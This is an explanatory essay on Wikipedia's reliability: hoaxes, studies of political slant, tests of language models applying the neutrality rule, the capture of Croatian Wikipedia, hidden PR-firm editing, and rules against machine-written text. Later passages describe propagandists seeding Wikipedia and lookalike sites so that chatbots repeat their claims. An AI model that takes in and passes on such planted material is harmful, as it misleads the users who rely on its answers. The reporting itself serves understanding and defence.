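People reviewing new edits or new pages catch most of the planted errors and hoaxes that are found quickly. This kind of review misses articles that become wrong without being edited. When a journal retracts a paper, every Wikipedia article that relies on it has a problem, but patrollers get no alert from the feed of new edits because no article has changed.

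Haohan Shi of Northwestern University and colleagues studied 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026). Editors had added just over half of the citations before the papers were retracted. They corrected many of these quickly, but the median correction took 3.68 years. Editors added another fifth after the papers were retracted, without warning readers.

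Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, Kumar and colleagues found only a weak tendency for those with more daily views to disappear sooner. The median hoax in this group had three views a day, about the same as an ordinary new article, but 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them. Most readers presumably wanted to learn about the subject and had no reason to doubt what they read. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war in India, passed a review for "good article" status and kept it for about five years.

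The average repair time is therefore a poor guide to how long an error will last on a particular obscure page, where only one reader may know enough to spot it. Magnus makes a related point about accuracy. In a small blind comparison with Britannica, one reviewer thought Wikipedia's entry on phenomenology was exemplary, while another found the one on bioethics bizarre. Magnus concluded that it is a mistake to treat all Wikipedia's entries as one population. For someone reading about medieval Tver, it is more useful to know whether anybody who reads Russian has checked the page than to know that editors usually revert vandalism within minutes.

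### Why machine-written errors are more like hoaxes

Much vandalism is recognizable from its wording, but a language model's errors come in grammatical, polished prose, with headings, links and footnotes in the right places. These qualities led Kumar and colleagues' raters to trust a hoax, and they used to take a hoaxer effort to produce. Wiki Education, which runs training programs for new editors, found invented citations less often than plausible text attached to a real source that did not support it, according to a summary of its report in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026).

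Ilyas Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who look for machine-written text, gives an early example in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. An article about an obscure beetle cited a real paper in a French journal, but the paper was about a crab and never mentioned the beetle. Zhemao's footnote on mining was very similar. She also worked in a similar way, translating what she could and filling the gaps with whatever sounded right. A reader who sees only the finished page can't tell a hoax from a language model's hallucination, even though the hallucination involves no intent to deceive.

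Language models also make the work much faster. Zhemao averaged one article every two or three weeks. The Signpost (2024) describes a user in a dispute over Albanian history who created three articles in one day, all of which researchers identified as AI-generated. The user had changed the outcome of the "War in Dibra" from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" about an hour before creating one of them, "Uprising in Dibra". Administrators later deleted the uprising article.

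In one respect, machine-written errors may be harder to find than the hoaxes in Kumar and colleagues' study. Their classifier depended heavily on two clues, new accounts and subjects that nobody had mentioned before. Neither clue is present when an honest, experienced editor pastes in a model's text about a real beetle. The study also excluded false facts in otherwise sound articles, because Wikipedia has no label for marking a single statement as a hoax. Its figures therefore don't show how long such statements last, although many of a model's errors are of this kind.

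People may simply get used to all this. In a blog post about repeating the experiment, *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus recalls that the early panic about Wikipedia's errors mostly faded without anyone resolving it, and considers whether the panic about AI will do the same. The computer scientist Jim Hendler had made the same comparison in a talk, but noted that Wikipedia's editors also changed their culture and practices to address some of the complaints. Magnus adds that ChatGPT has no culture or practices in that sense, so any improvement would have to come from refining the models.

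## Slanted articles, editors who disagree, and language models given the same rule

An article can be slanted even if every sentence is true. Its wording may favor one side, or it may give a minor view too much space and a major one too little. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) call these two parts of the neutral point of view rule "tone" and "due weight." A reader can often judge tone from a single sentence. Judging due weight takes much more work, because the reader has to find out which views appear in reliable sources and how prominent each one is. Most statistical studies therefore measure only tone.

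### Counting party phrases

One way to measure slant is to count phrases that one US party uses much more than the other, such as "death tax" instead of "estate tax". The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro built such an index for newspapers. Its 1,000 phrases come from 2005 speeches in Congress, according to an article in Observatório da Imprensa. The slant score is negative for text that favors Democratic phrases and positive for text that favors Republican ones.

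Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, applied the index to 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on the same US political topics, all from June 2012. The researchers only compared the two versions, so they did not need to know what a perfectly neutral article on abortion would look like. They also calculated "bias", the slant without its plus or minus sign. Two articles with slants of −0.2 and +0.2 have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.2.

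| Average per article | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Party phrases | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |

Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic, Wikipedia somewhat more, though the difference varied by topic. Wikipedia's articles on civil rights leaned more Democratic than Britannica's, while its articles on immigration leaned more Republican.

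Longer articles have more room for party phrases, and length accounts for about two thirds of the difference in bias between Wikipedia and Britannica. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased. Someone who reads a whole Wikipedia article will still see more slanted phrases than in Britannica, but someone who reads only a paragraph or two probably won't.

The phrase index includes some phrases, such as "Saddam Hussein", that have no natural alternative, so using them is weak evidence of a writer's politics. Greenstein and Zhu asked a copy editor to find the phrases that did have alternatives, repeated the analysis with those 638, and got similar results. The index also can't score articles that contain none of its phrases. Johnson and colleagues note that these made up 60% of English Wikipedia's articles on US politics in an earlier study by Greenstein and Zhu.

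Among Wikipedia articles of the same length, those with twice as many revisions had a bias about 0.01 lower. The average gap between Wikipedia and Britannica was 0.07, so if the pattern held, closing it through revision alone would take seven doublings, or 128 times as many revisions. The average article already had 1,924 revisions. The most heavily revised articles were close to Britannica's level, but most articles are never revised that much.

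This part of the study compares different articles on one date, so it can't show that revision made any particular article more neutral. Greenstein and Zhu's earlier study followed Wikipedia's political articles over ten years. It found that large numbers of contributors reduced bias, but "most articles change only mildly from their initial slant", as Observatório da Imprensa quotes it.

### Teams with opposing politics

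A few revisions by editors who disagree may improve an article more than many revisions by editors who agree. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) looked for this effect in more than 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science.

Most editors don't state their politics, so the researchers inferred them from where each editor had written. They took articles that Wikipedia files under American liberalism or American conservatism, and measured how much text each editor had added to each group:

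conservative share = (text added to conservative articles + a) ÷ (text added to both groups + a + b)

The constants a and b keep the share near the middle for people who have only fixed a few typos. The researchers then converted the share to a score from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). They defined a team's polarization as the variance of its members' scores, which is the average squared distance from the team's mean. A team with two editors at −0.8 and two at +0.8 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.64, while a team of four moderates at 0 has the same mean but a variance of 0.

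More polarized teams had better articles, and the link was strongest for politics. An increase of one unit in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by nearly 19 for political articles and by about two for social issues and science. One unit is the difference between a team that agrees completely and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the calculation used variance on that scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds for political articles by about 12%.

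Mixed teams might do better because of how they discuss articles on talk pages. Polarized teams argued at greater length but with fewer personal attacks. They kept to a narrower range of subjects, described them in more varied terms, and cited Wikipedia's rules more often. The balance between the sides also seems to matter. Editors who responded to a survey described bitter conflicts when one person took on a like-minded group, and these often ended in bans. People on Serbian Wikipedia also regard political division among editors as a strength, according to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023). The paper compares that edition with neighboring ones, including Croatian Wikipedia, which a single faction controlled for years.

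These findings are encouraging, but the main measurements are all rough. Someone who writes a lot about conservatism may be a conservative or a critic who monitors those pages. The researchers invited 500 editors to take the survey and got 118 replies, but could use only 28 to check the political scores. Among those 28, the correlation between the score and the editor's stated party was 0.35, so the score explains only about an eighth of the variation in party.

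The quality grades came from software that predicts how Wikipedia's editors would grade an article. It gets the exact grade right 63% of the time. A high grade means that an article resembles those that editors have graded highly, not that it is neutral.

The correlation also does not prove that mixing a team improves its article. The researchers controlled for length, number of edits and number of editors, but people chose which articles to work on. Those willing to work with opponents may be better editors, or a good article on an important subject may attract both sides. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that teams mixed at random might not do better than uniform ones.

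### What nobody present disputes

Even a well-balanced team can correct only what a member notices and objects to. Democrats and Republicans could argue for months over an article on inheritance tax without noticing that it covers only the United States. A missing article is even harder to notice because there is no text to object to. According to Johnson and colleagues, researchers studying English Wikipedia's coverage of US politics attribute most topic-level bias to missing articles rather than to the content of existing ones.

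The best-known gap is in biographies. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) reports that fewer than 19% of English Wikipedia's 1.5 million biographies were about women. Part of the gap reflects whom historians and journalists have written about, which Wikipedia's editors can't change. But editors do decide which articles to delete, and Tripodi examined more than 20,000 biographies they had nominated.

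Women's share of Wikipedia biographies rose from 16.83% in 2017 to 18.25% in 2020, according to Numlock Sunday's *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*, but their share of the biographies nominated for deletion each month was consistently above 25%. At 25%, a woman's biography was about one and a half times as likely as a man's to be nominated. In April 2017, when women's share of nominations reached 41%, it was more than three times as likely.

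These ratios don't by themselves prove that editors apply a stricter standard to women. Volunteers hold events called edit-a-thons to write missing biographies of women, so women's biographies may be newer on average, and new articles are probably more likely to be challenged. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) accounts for article age better by measuring how soon after creation each biography is nominated for deletion. Editors nominated women's biographies sooner than men's but took longer to agree on deleting them. Johnson and colleagues describe the research on gender and deletion as mixed, so the gap in coverage is much better established than deletion's role in it.

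### The argument over political balance

Some critics think Wikipedia's political slant is too deep for its existing editors to correct. Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, published nine proposals for reform in 2025. He wants Wikipedia to allow competing articles on the same subject, abolish its lists of disfavored sources, return to an early version of the neutrality rule, let readers rate articles, and reveal who its most powerful editors are.

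In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, the researcher David Rozado tried to measure political slant in English Wikipedia. He collected passages that mentioned politicians, judges, journalists and other politically charged names, then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, to label each mention as positive, neutral or negative. On average, passages about right-leaning public figures were mildly to moderately more negative than passages about left-leaning ones. Rozado found no such pattern for British members of parliament or American think tanks, which suggests that the method doesn't automatically produce one.

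The cause of the difference is harder to determine. Johnson and colleagues, four of whom work at the Wikimedia Foundation, warn that this kind of analysis usually fails to separate tone from content. A calm, fair sentence about a politician's fraud conviction still sounds negative because of what happened. They recommend comparing each article with the sources it cites, which could separate slanted writing from unfavorable facts or unfavorable press coverage. They also urge caution about using language models as judges, partly because most commercial models have trained on Wikipedia. Rozado's result is reasonable evidence that sentiment differs, but weaker evidence that the articles break the neutrality rule.

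The critics have a stronger argument about sources. Due weight depends on what reliable sources say, and editors decide which sources are reliable. If they judge left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers by different standards, an article can follow the rule exactly and still be slanted. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found a moderate liberal lean in the news sources that English Wikipedia cites, though they could match only 16.6% of its 29 million citations to a political score.

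The usual reply to the charge that Wikipedia bans sources for their opinions is that it judges them on accuracy rather than politics. A government website may be very biased and still be a reliable source for the government's position. English Wikipedia's list of frequently disputed sources records what editors have agreed so far, and they can depart from it in a particular case. These points answer the charge, but they don't show that editors judge accuracy evenhandedly. Testing that would require checking the accuracy of many sources without relying on the editors' ratings.

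Competing articles might also have a drawback. Wikipedia has only one article on each subject, so people who want to influence it have to work with their opponents. Shi and colleagues think this helps explain why mixed teams form. If each side could write its own version, readers would see the disagreement more clearly, but neither side would have to answer the other's objections.

### Can a model apply the neutrality rule?

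Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule as editors do. The researchers looked only at biased wording, because due weight depends on sources outside the text.

The researchers asked three models, GPT-4 (January 2024 version), ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, to label 300 sentences "biased" or "neutral". The sentences came from passages that Wikipedia's editors had rewritten for neutrality between 2004 and 2019, half from before a rewrite and half from after. Some prompts included Wikipedia's own explanation of its neutrality rule, and some included ten examples of editors' decisions.

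Across all the prompts, the models were right 58% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The best combination, GPT-4 with Wikipedia's explanation, reached 63%. For each model, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled far too many sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium labeled too few.

The models relied heavily on conspicuous words to judge bias. For example, GPT-4 labeled a sentence biased because it contained the word "hypocrite", although the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama one.

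But the task was hard, and a perfect score may not have been possible. Each label came from one editor's decision, and that editor had seen the whole article, while the models saw only a sentence or so. In an earlier experiment, ordinary people found the biased word in a sentence only 37% of the time. No panel of editors took the 2024 test, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed with the labels.

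### Repairs that readers liked

GPT-4 did better when the researchers told it that a sentence was biased and asked it to fix the sentence. On average, it removed 79% of the words that the human editor had removed, but the editor had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 did. Not counting common words like "the", editors typically deleted two or three words and added one or two, while GPT-4 deleted about six and added eight.

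Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary made its deletions more precise but less complete. With the simplest prompt, the share of its deletions that matched the editor's rose from 37% to 47%, but the share of the editor's deleted words that it also removed fell from 77% to 67%.

Some of the extra changes made the text worse. An editor had deleted "noted" from "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", but one of GPT-4's versions replaced the word with a longer compliment, describing Brady as "widely recognized" for contributions to photography. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) also complained that language models often write in an overly positive or promotional tone.

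In other cases, GPT-4 arguably applied the rule better than the editor did. One article stated that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is if anything a stronger claim. One of GPT-4's versions said the clinic "claims to treat" them.

The researchers also showed pairs of repairs to 147 Americans recruited online, without revealing which was GPT-4's. These raters chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent about 61% of the time. They may have been responding partly to grammar and style, which GPT-4 had also tidied up. The raters were more like Wikipedia's readers than its editors, who would have to check whether eight new words agreed with the source. A repair that readers prefer can therefore still make more work for volunteers.

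### Newer models and tools in use

All three models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2025 or 2026, so the 63% figure is a poor guide to what current models can do. More recent work uses the neutrality rule for somewhat different purposes.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several language models to judge the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model. The prompt included a definition of neutrality inspired by Wikipedia's rule. When the researchers removed the definition and reran the test on 100 pairs of articles, the judgments barely changed. The older models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested also did about as well without the rule as with it. Models may already have a general idea of neutrality that a short definition barely changes. Stable judgments could still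 be wrong, and this check did not compare them with those of Wikipedia's editors.

*Beyond Similarity* (2026) has a model rewrite single sentences using excerpts from the neutrality policy. The instructions forbid adding facts, sources or viewpoints, and tell the model to leave a sentence unchanged if the policy calls for missing information. A model that followed these instructions would not have added a compliment to Mathew Brady. It also could not add a missing view, so this approach can improve tone but not due weight.

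Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people should find biased passages and let a model draft the repairs. The Wikimedia Foundation's Tone Check reverses these roles. It uses a small language model to look for promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language in text that someone is about to publish, according to Wikipedia's *Edit check/Tone Check*. The author can then revise the text or dismiss the warning.

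By default, the warning appears only when the model's confidence is at least 0.8. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, the model's labels at that level matched volunteers' judgments about 95% of the time in testing. GPT-4 had to label every sentence, including the difficult ones, so this figure doesn't mean that the small model is better than GPT-4 was.

The Wikimedia Foundation began a trial of Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025. In the Foundation's early results, authors had dismissed at least one warning in 57% of the published edits where the check appeared, and the rate at which other editors reverted new text had not changed significantly. Some of those dismissals may have been correct, since an author may know that a harsh word comes from a quotation.

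A related tool points newcomers to passages in existing articles that may need a more neutral tone. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* reports that in a 2026 trial on four Wikipedias, including the English one, newcomers' completion rate was 38.7% higher with this task than with the standard copyediting task, with no drop in edit quality. The Foundation made the tool available to everyone on those four sites in July. The trial shows that newcomers will take on this work, but the completion rate doesn't measure how much more neutral the articles became.

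## Croatian Wikipedia and hidden paid editing

Reverts, blocks and talk-page debates improve articles only if the people in charge want accurate articles. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators with far-right views ran Croatian Wikipedia. They rewrote parts of the country's history and blocked editors who objected. Editors secretly paid by companies or governments also slant articles, but they usually lack administrator powers and have to hide from administrators.

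### How a small group took over

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another. A joint Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia opened in 2002, and separate national editions followed within about a year. Between 2005 and 2007, the founders of the Croatian edition became much less active and a second generation of administrators took over, according to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, which draws on interviews with 15 people in 2022. For a time, one of the new administrators was almost the only active "bureaucrat", an editor who can appoint and remove administrators. Anyone who wanted to become an administrator had to be on good terms with this person's circle.

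Another leading administrator gathered a personal following and set up private chats on Discord and Telegram. The group agreed on its positions there, then presented them on the site as the general view. This administrator also installed friendly colleagues, including two "checkusers", who can see technical data such as the internet address behind an account. Wikipedia relies on checkusers to find "sockpuppets", extra accounts that one person uses to pose as several people. A volunteer with powers across all language editions told the researchers that one of the checkusers later fabricated data to support a claim of innocence.

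The group used its own sockpuppets to rig elections of administrators. Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* explains that the sockpuppets also made the group's policies look popular. An apparent consensus of many editors could therefore be the opinion of a few people. The Wikimedia Foundation later concluded that the group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

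### The rewritten history

The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, the third largest concentration camp in Europe during the Second World War. The Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement, ran the camp while they governed a Nazi puppet state. Their regime massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the much lower victim counts of known Holocaust deniers at least as much weight as historians' estimates.

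Under the neutral point of view rule, a denier's figure deserves very little space. Placing it beside a historian's figure can look balanced, especially to a reader who doesn't know which authors are historians.

In June 2021 the Foundation published a "disinformation assessment" by an anonymous outside expert, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that the expert found the group had also played down UN convictions of Croatians for war crimes in the 1990s and relied on biased, unreliable sources. Verifiability offered little protection because the group could overrule anyone who objected to a source.

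### Why complaints failed

Croatian Wikipedia had no blocking policy in force, and its page about administrators didn't describe how to remove them. One editor told the researchers that the site had "admins who behave like medieval lords". This editor remembered an administrator blocking someone for pointing out the site's far-right bias, supposedly for hate speech. Administrators repeatedly deleted another editor's work on LGBT topics over details of language or style. The administrators cited rules but applied them selectively.

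A blocked editor can normally ask a different administrator to review the block. On Croatian Wikipedia, the reviewer would probably have belonged to the same group as the administrator who imposed it.

Editors had been complaining since about 2007, and journalists had been reporting on the problem since 2010. In 2013, a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers discuss matters that affect several language editions, raised concerns about far-right propaganda (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*). But each edition chooses its own administrators, and the Foundation's staff rarely intervene in local decisions. The group stayed in power for another seven years.

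The expert called the failure of the Meta-Wiki process and the lack of any good alternative a "significant weakness" in Wikipedia's governance. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks" of separate editions for such similar languages.

### What changed in 2020

Volunteers finally broke the group's hold. In November 2020, a new discussion on Meta-Wiki ended with the group's leader, whose username was Kubura, being banned from all Wikimedia sites. Many of the other administrators had lost their positions by then. The Foundation's expert began work only in February 2021, so the assessment explained a takeover that volunteers had already ended. When readers objected that the Foundation was getting too much credit, Smallbones agreed that the credit belonged to the volunteers, who had tried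 for ten years with little help.

The new administrators started writing the missing rules. By July 2022 the site had basic policies on administrators' conduct, though its blocking policy was still a proposal that October. One editor wrote an article on Croatia's minority languages and found it was welcome, although such an article would have been "impossible" under the old administrators.

The articles took longer to repair. Editors could use edit histories to find and undo what the group had done to a page, but they could not restore what the many contributors who left during those years would have written. Some of those contributors came back. A newer administrator told the researchers that fighting vandalism took up much of the time needed for other work, such as developing rules.

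The expert recommended choosing administrators jointly with the other Serbo-Croatian editions and exploring a full merger, partly because the banned administrators might return under new names. In 2026 the editions were still separate.

### Why the neighboring editions fared better

The expert traced the takeover partly to the original split, which let editors sort themselves by political view and left each new edition with fewer people to disagree. But the Serbian and Bosnian editions split off too, and no single group seems to have seized either. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* therefore looks for other differences, starting with how attractive each edition was to anyone wanting to spread propaganda. The editor and reader figures below are monthly averages since 2016.

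| | Serbian | Croatian | Serbo-Croatian | Bosnian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 662,000 | 213,000 | 457,000 | 90,000 |
| Active editors | 318 | 181 | 40 | 44 |
| Readers' devices | 4 million | 4 million | 2 million | 1 million |

The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions had fewer readers than the Croatian one. Nationalist stories also had less appeal on the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one editor called a place for "outcasts" from the national projects. These differences can't explain the Serbian case, because the Serbian edition had as many readers as the Croatian one and was just as tempting to nationalists.

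According to one of its founders, Serbian Wikipedia initially gave administrator powers to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat powers after two. Although propagandists could qualify too, the policy brought in many people with different politics, and the researchers think this made it harder for any faction to take control. The edition also adopted rules for removing administrators. Only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits could vote in administrator elections, so new sockpuppets were of little use. A local nonprofit, Wikimedia Serbia, ran outreach projects and drew outside attention to the site.

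These explanations are plausible, but the study can't separate them because the two editions it compares differed in all these ways at once. Serbian also has more native speakers to recruit from. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, so they held the interviews in English. They contacted two former Croatian administrators who had reportedly played key roles, but neither replied.

Recent events have made the comparison less clear. On 30 March 2026 the Foundation globally banned at least six administrators and very active editors of Serbian Wikipedia, and three more administrators then gave up their powers. Serbian magazines had reported nationalist slant in articles on the Yugoslav Wars and pro-government wording about anti-corruption protests. But an experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six had no apparent connection to each other and included both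 supporters and opponents of the government. The Serbian articles may well have been slanted, but nobody has shown that a single faction ran the site.

As usual, the Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans. Secrecy can protect people who complain, and several people who helped Bluerasberry and colleagues asked to remain anonymous for their safety. But it also prevents other volunteers from judging whether the decision was fair, and some Serbian editors protested in an open letter. An outside authority that can remove a captured group of administrators can also make mistakes, and the community had no evidence to check this decision against.

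Croatian Wikipedia may not be the only captured edition. Editors of Azerbaijani Wikipedia have complained of misused blocks, decisions made in private chat groups, and revisionist articles on the Armenian Genocide. A request for comment led to one administrator's removal in 2019, but a volunteer handling the request acknowledged that the problems went deeper.

### Hidden paid accounts

Most people who want to manipulate Wikipedia have no administrators on their side, and some pay others to edit for them. In 2012 Wikipedia's editors reported suspicious activity suggesting paid editing by about 250 accounts, and traced it to a firm called Wiki-PR, according to doc.surf's *conflict of interest editing on wikipedia*. *Wikimedia foundation cracks down on sockpuppets paid editing wikipedia* (2013) reports that by September 2013 they had confirmed more than 300 accounts and suspected 84 others.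 It was the largest such network known at the time. Volunteers had already shut down or banned more than 250 accounts when the Wikimedia Foundation publicly responded that October.

Investigators can look for networks like this by checking where accounts overlap in the public edit histories. If several supposedly unrelated accounts keep editing the same few pages, a checkuser can compare their technical data. ISD's *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022) shows what outsiders can learn from the public histories. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, started with accounts that had edited English Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and were later blocked by administrators, and mapped which other pages they had edited. The map suggested that the accounts had divided edits on similar pages among themselves to avoid detection. Because the study covered only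 blocked accounts, it doesn't show how many similar ones editors have missed.

Some suspicious patterns are visible only when Wikipedia's language editions are compared. Grnrchst (2025), in *The article in the most languages*, investigated why David Woodard, a relatively obscure artist, had articles in 335 Wikipedia projects, more than any country had. Someone reading only one of them might have thought nothing of it, but the total was suspicious. Editors have since deleted some of the pages that Grnrchst cited as evidence.

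In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had arranged hidden Wikipedia edits for powerful clients. Its reporter Claire Wilmot writes in *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* that the firm hired middlemen without disclosing it, which broke both Wikipedia's terms and the industry's code of conduct. The investigation found a network of 26 sockpuppet accounts. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describing the findings in *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, says consultants removed criticism and independent evaluations from the article on AGRA, an African farming initiative that the Gates Foundation backs.

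Checking each sentence against its source would not catch an edit like that, because every sentence left in the article might be true. But the edit history keeps the deleted text, so a suspicious reader can find it. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli argues that small edits are effective "precisely because they are hardly noticeable".

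### Who acts on the evidence

Croatian Wikipedia had the same public edit histories. Anyone could look up which accounts had changed the Jasenovac article, and editors were complaining about the administrators years before the problem was at its worst, but they had no one independent with the power to act. Editors who exposed the Wiki-PR accounts could take their evidence to administrators who had no part in the scheme, whereas on Croatian Wikipedia the people who judged complaints belonged to the group accused.

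Some of the evidence was also private. The group planned in chats that left no trace on the site, and only checkusers could see who was behind an account. Once the group had its own checkusers, ordinary editors couldn't verify a claim that a critic was running sockpuppets or that an ally was not running them.

Open records are therefore very useful for finding manipulation, but removing it depends on who controls appeals. The same applies to an encyclopedia controlled by one owner, such as Grokipedia.

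### How AI changes the cost

Paid editing used to require someone who could write in Wikipedia's neutral, encyclopedic style, but a language model can now do that for anyone. Sage Ross, chief technology officer of Wiki Education and a longtime Wikipedia editor, made this point at a September 2026 panel summarized in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Editors have traditionally judged newcomers partly by whether their writing is coherent and shows knowledge of the subject, and Ross said AI "really breaks down those signals". It also lets one person promote a client "at a much higher scale".

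Even with better prose, twenty-six accounts that share a client still have to edit that client's pages, and the edit histories still show which accounts did. But a model could help a manipulator make more convincing unrelated edits from each account, so investigators may have to search through many more edits to find the overlap.

People who manipulate Wikipedia can now also reach users of AI tools. beSpacific's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* quotes the Bureau describing Wikipedia as a key source for chatbots and AI search summaries. According to Wiki Education's summary of the panel, chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets. The summary gives no figures for how fast this happens or how many pages it affects, so the claim is better treated as an experienced editor's observation than as a measurement.

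The reasoning behind it is sound, at least. An article with three views a day used to be a poor place for propaganda. But if a chatbot draws on that article, the article's claims can reach people who never open Wikipedia and may not be counted in its page views. An obscure article also has fewer readers who might object.

Some propagandists plan to avoid Wikipedia's editors altogether. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The company planned a large network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence people and chatbots. These are only plans, and they don't show that any chatbot has repeated the material. An operator that runs its own site needs no sockpuppets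 and can ignore complaints, but it has to get chatbots to rely on a site without Wikipedia's reputation.

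## English Wikipedia's rules on text written by language models

English Wikipedia had rules against most of what language models do badly long before such models existed. An editor can remove an unsupported claim under the verifiability rule, or a flattering adjective under the neutral point of view rule, no matter who or what wrote it. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* gives this as the reason the site still had no single, detailed AI policy in November 2025. But these rules require editors to find and fix each bad statement individually. A chatbot can write an article faster than a volunteer can check a few of its footnotes, so many editors wanted rules that would let them remove such text without checking every line.

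### From a cleanup project to a prohibition

In December 2023 volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair machine-written text. Its members tag pages, rewrite them or nominate them for deletion, with the same powers as any other editor. Lebleu, a founding member, explains in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that most editors opposed AI content but disagreed on how to deal with it, so early attempts at a broad policy failed. The community first agreed on narrower rules. For example, it restricted AI-generated images and allowed editors to strike out or hide talk-page comments that a model had obviously written.

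Deleting an article usually takes a week of discussion. In August 2025 editors adopted a criterion known as G15, which allows speedy deletion in the clearest AI cases. One editor flags a page, and an administrator checks that it meets the conditions, then removes it without discussion.

G15 covers pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that apparently nobody reviewed. Evidence includes text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a mention of the model's last training update. Alex Lum, an administrator quoted in Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, has seen people leave in the chatbot's closing offer to rewrite the text. Clearly wrong citations also count, including those that name nonexistent books or papers and those that lead to something unrelated, such as a paper on a beetle cited in an article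 about computer science.

An administrator can infer from evidence like this that the person who posted the page had not read it. Lebleu reasons that someone who missed a chatbot's greeting probably checked nothing else either. But G15 is easy to avoid. Deleting the greeting and the dead links is probably enough, even if the remaining citations are to real sources that don't support the statements attached to them. Lebleu called speedy deletion a "band-aid" for the most obvious cases.

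Under the next rule, which was very short, language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". Willison (2025) dates its adoption as a guideline to 24 November. It did not mention existing articles, so someone could add ten machine-written paragraphs to an old article without breaking it. A longer version failed to pass, although the discussion showed that editors wanted a rule with similar aims. Meanwhile, Lebleu recalls in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, administrators received more and more reports about language models, and "editors were being overwhelmed".

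On 20 March 2026 editors accepted a much broader text, which Lebleu had proposed. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under a separate guideline.

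Editors soon narrowed the exception for improvements. On 23 March, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quoted the guideline as allowing "refinements", which could mean almost any change that added no new facts. Four days later, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (Boing Boing, 2026) quoted a version that allowed only "basic copyedits". Both versions warn that a model may go beyond what the editor asked and change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it.

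404 Media reported the vote as 40 to 2, and MediaPost's *Wikipedia Bans Most AI-Generated Content, Advertisers May Benefit* reported it as 44 to 2, though MediaPost also attributes the decision to a "board" when volunteers made it in an open request for comment. The difference hardly matters because support was above 95% on either count.

The guideline applies only to English Wikipedia and does not affect ClueBot NG and similar tools. German Wikipedia had adopted a stricter ban in February, which Lebleu said helped make the English guideline possible. Spanish Wikipedia has a full ban, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*.

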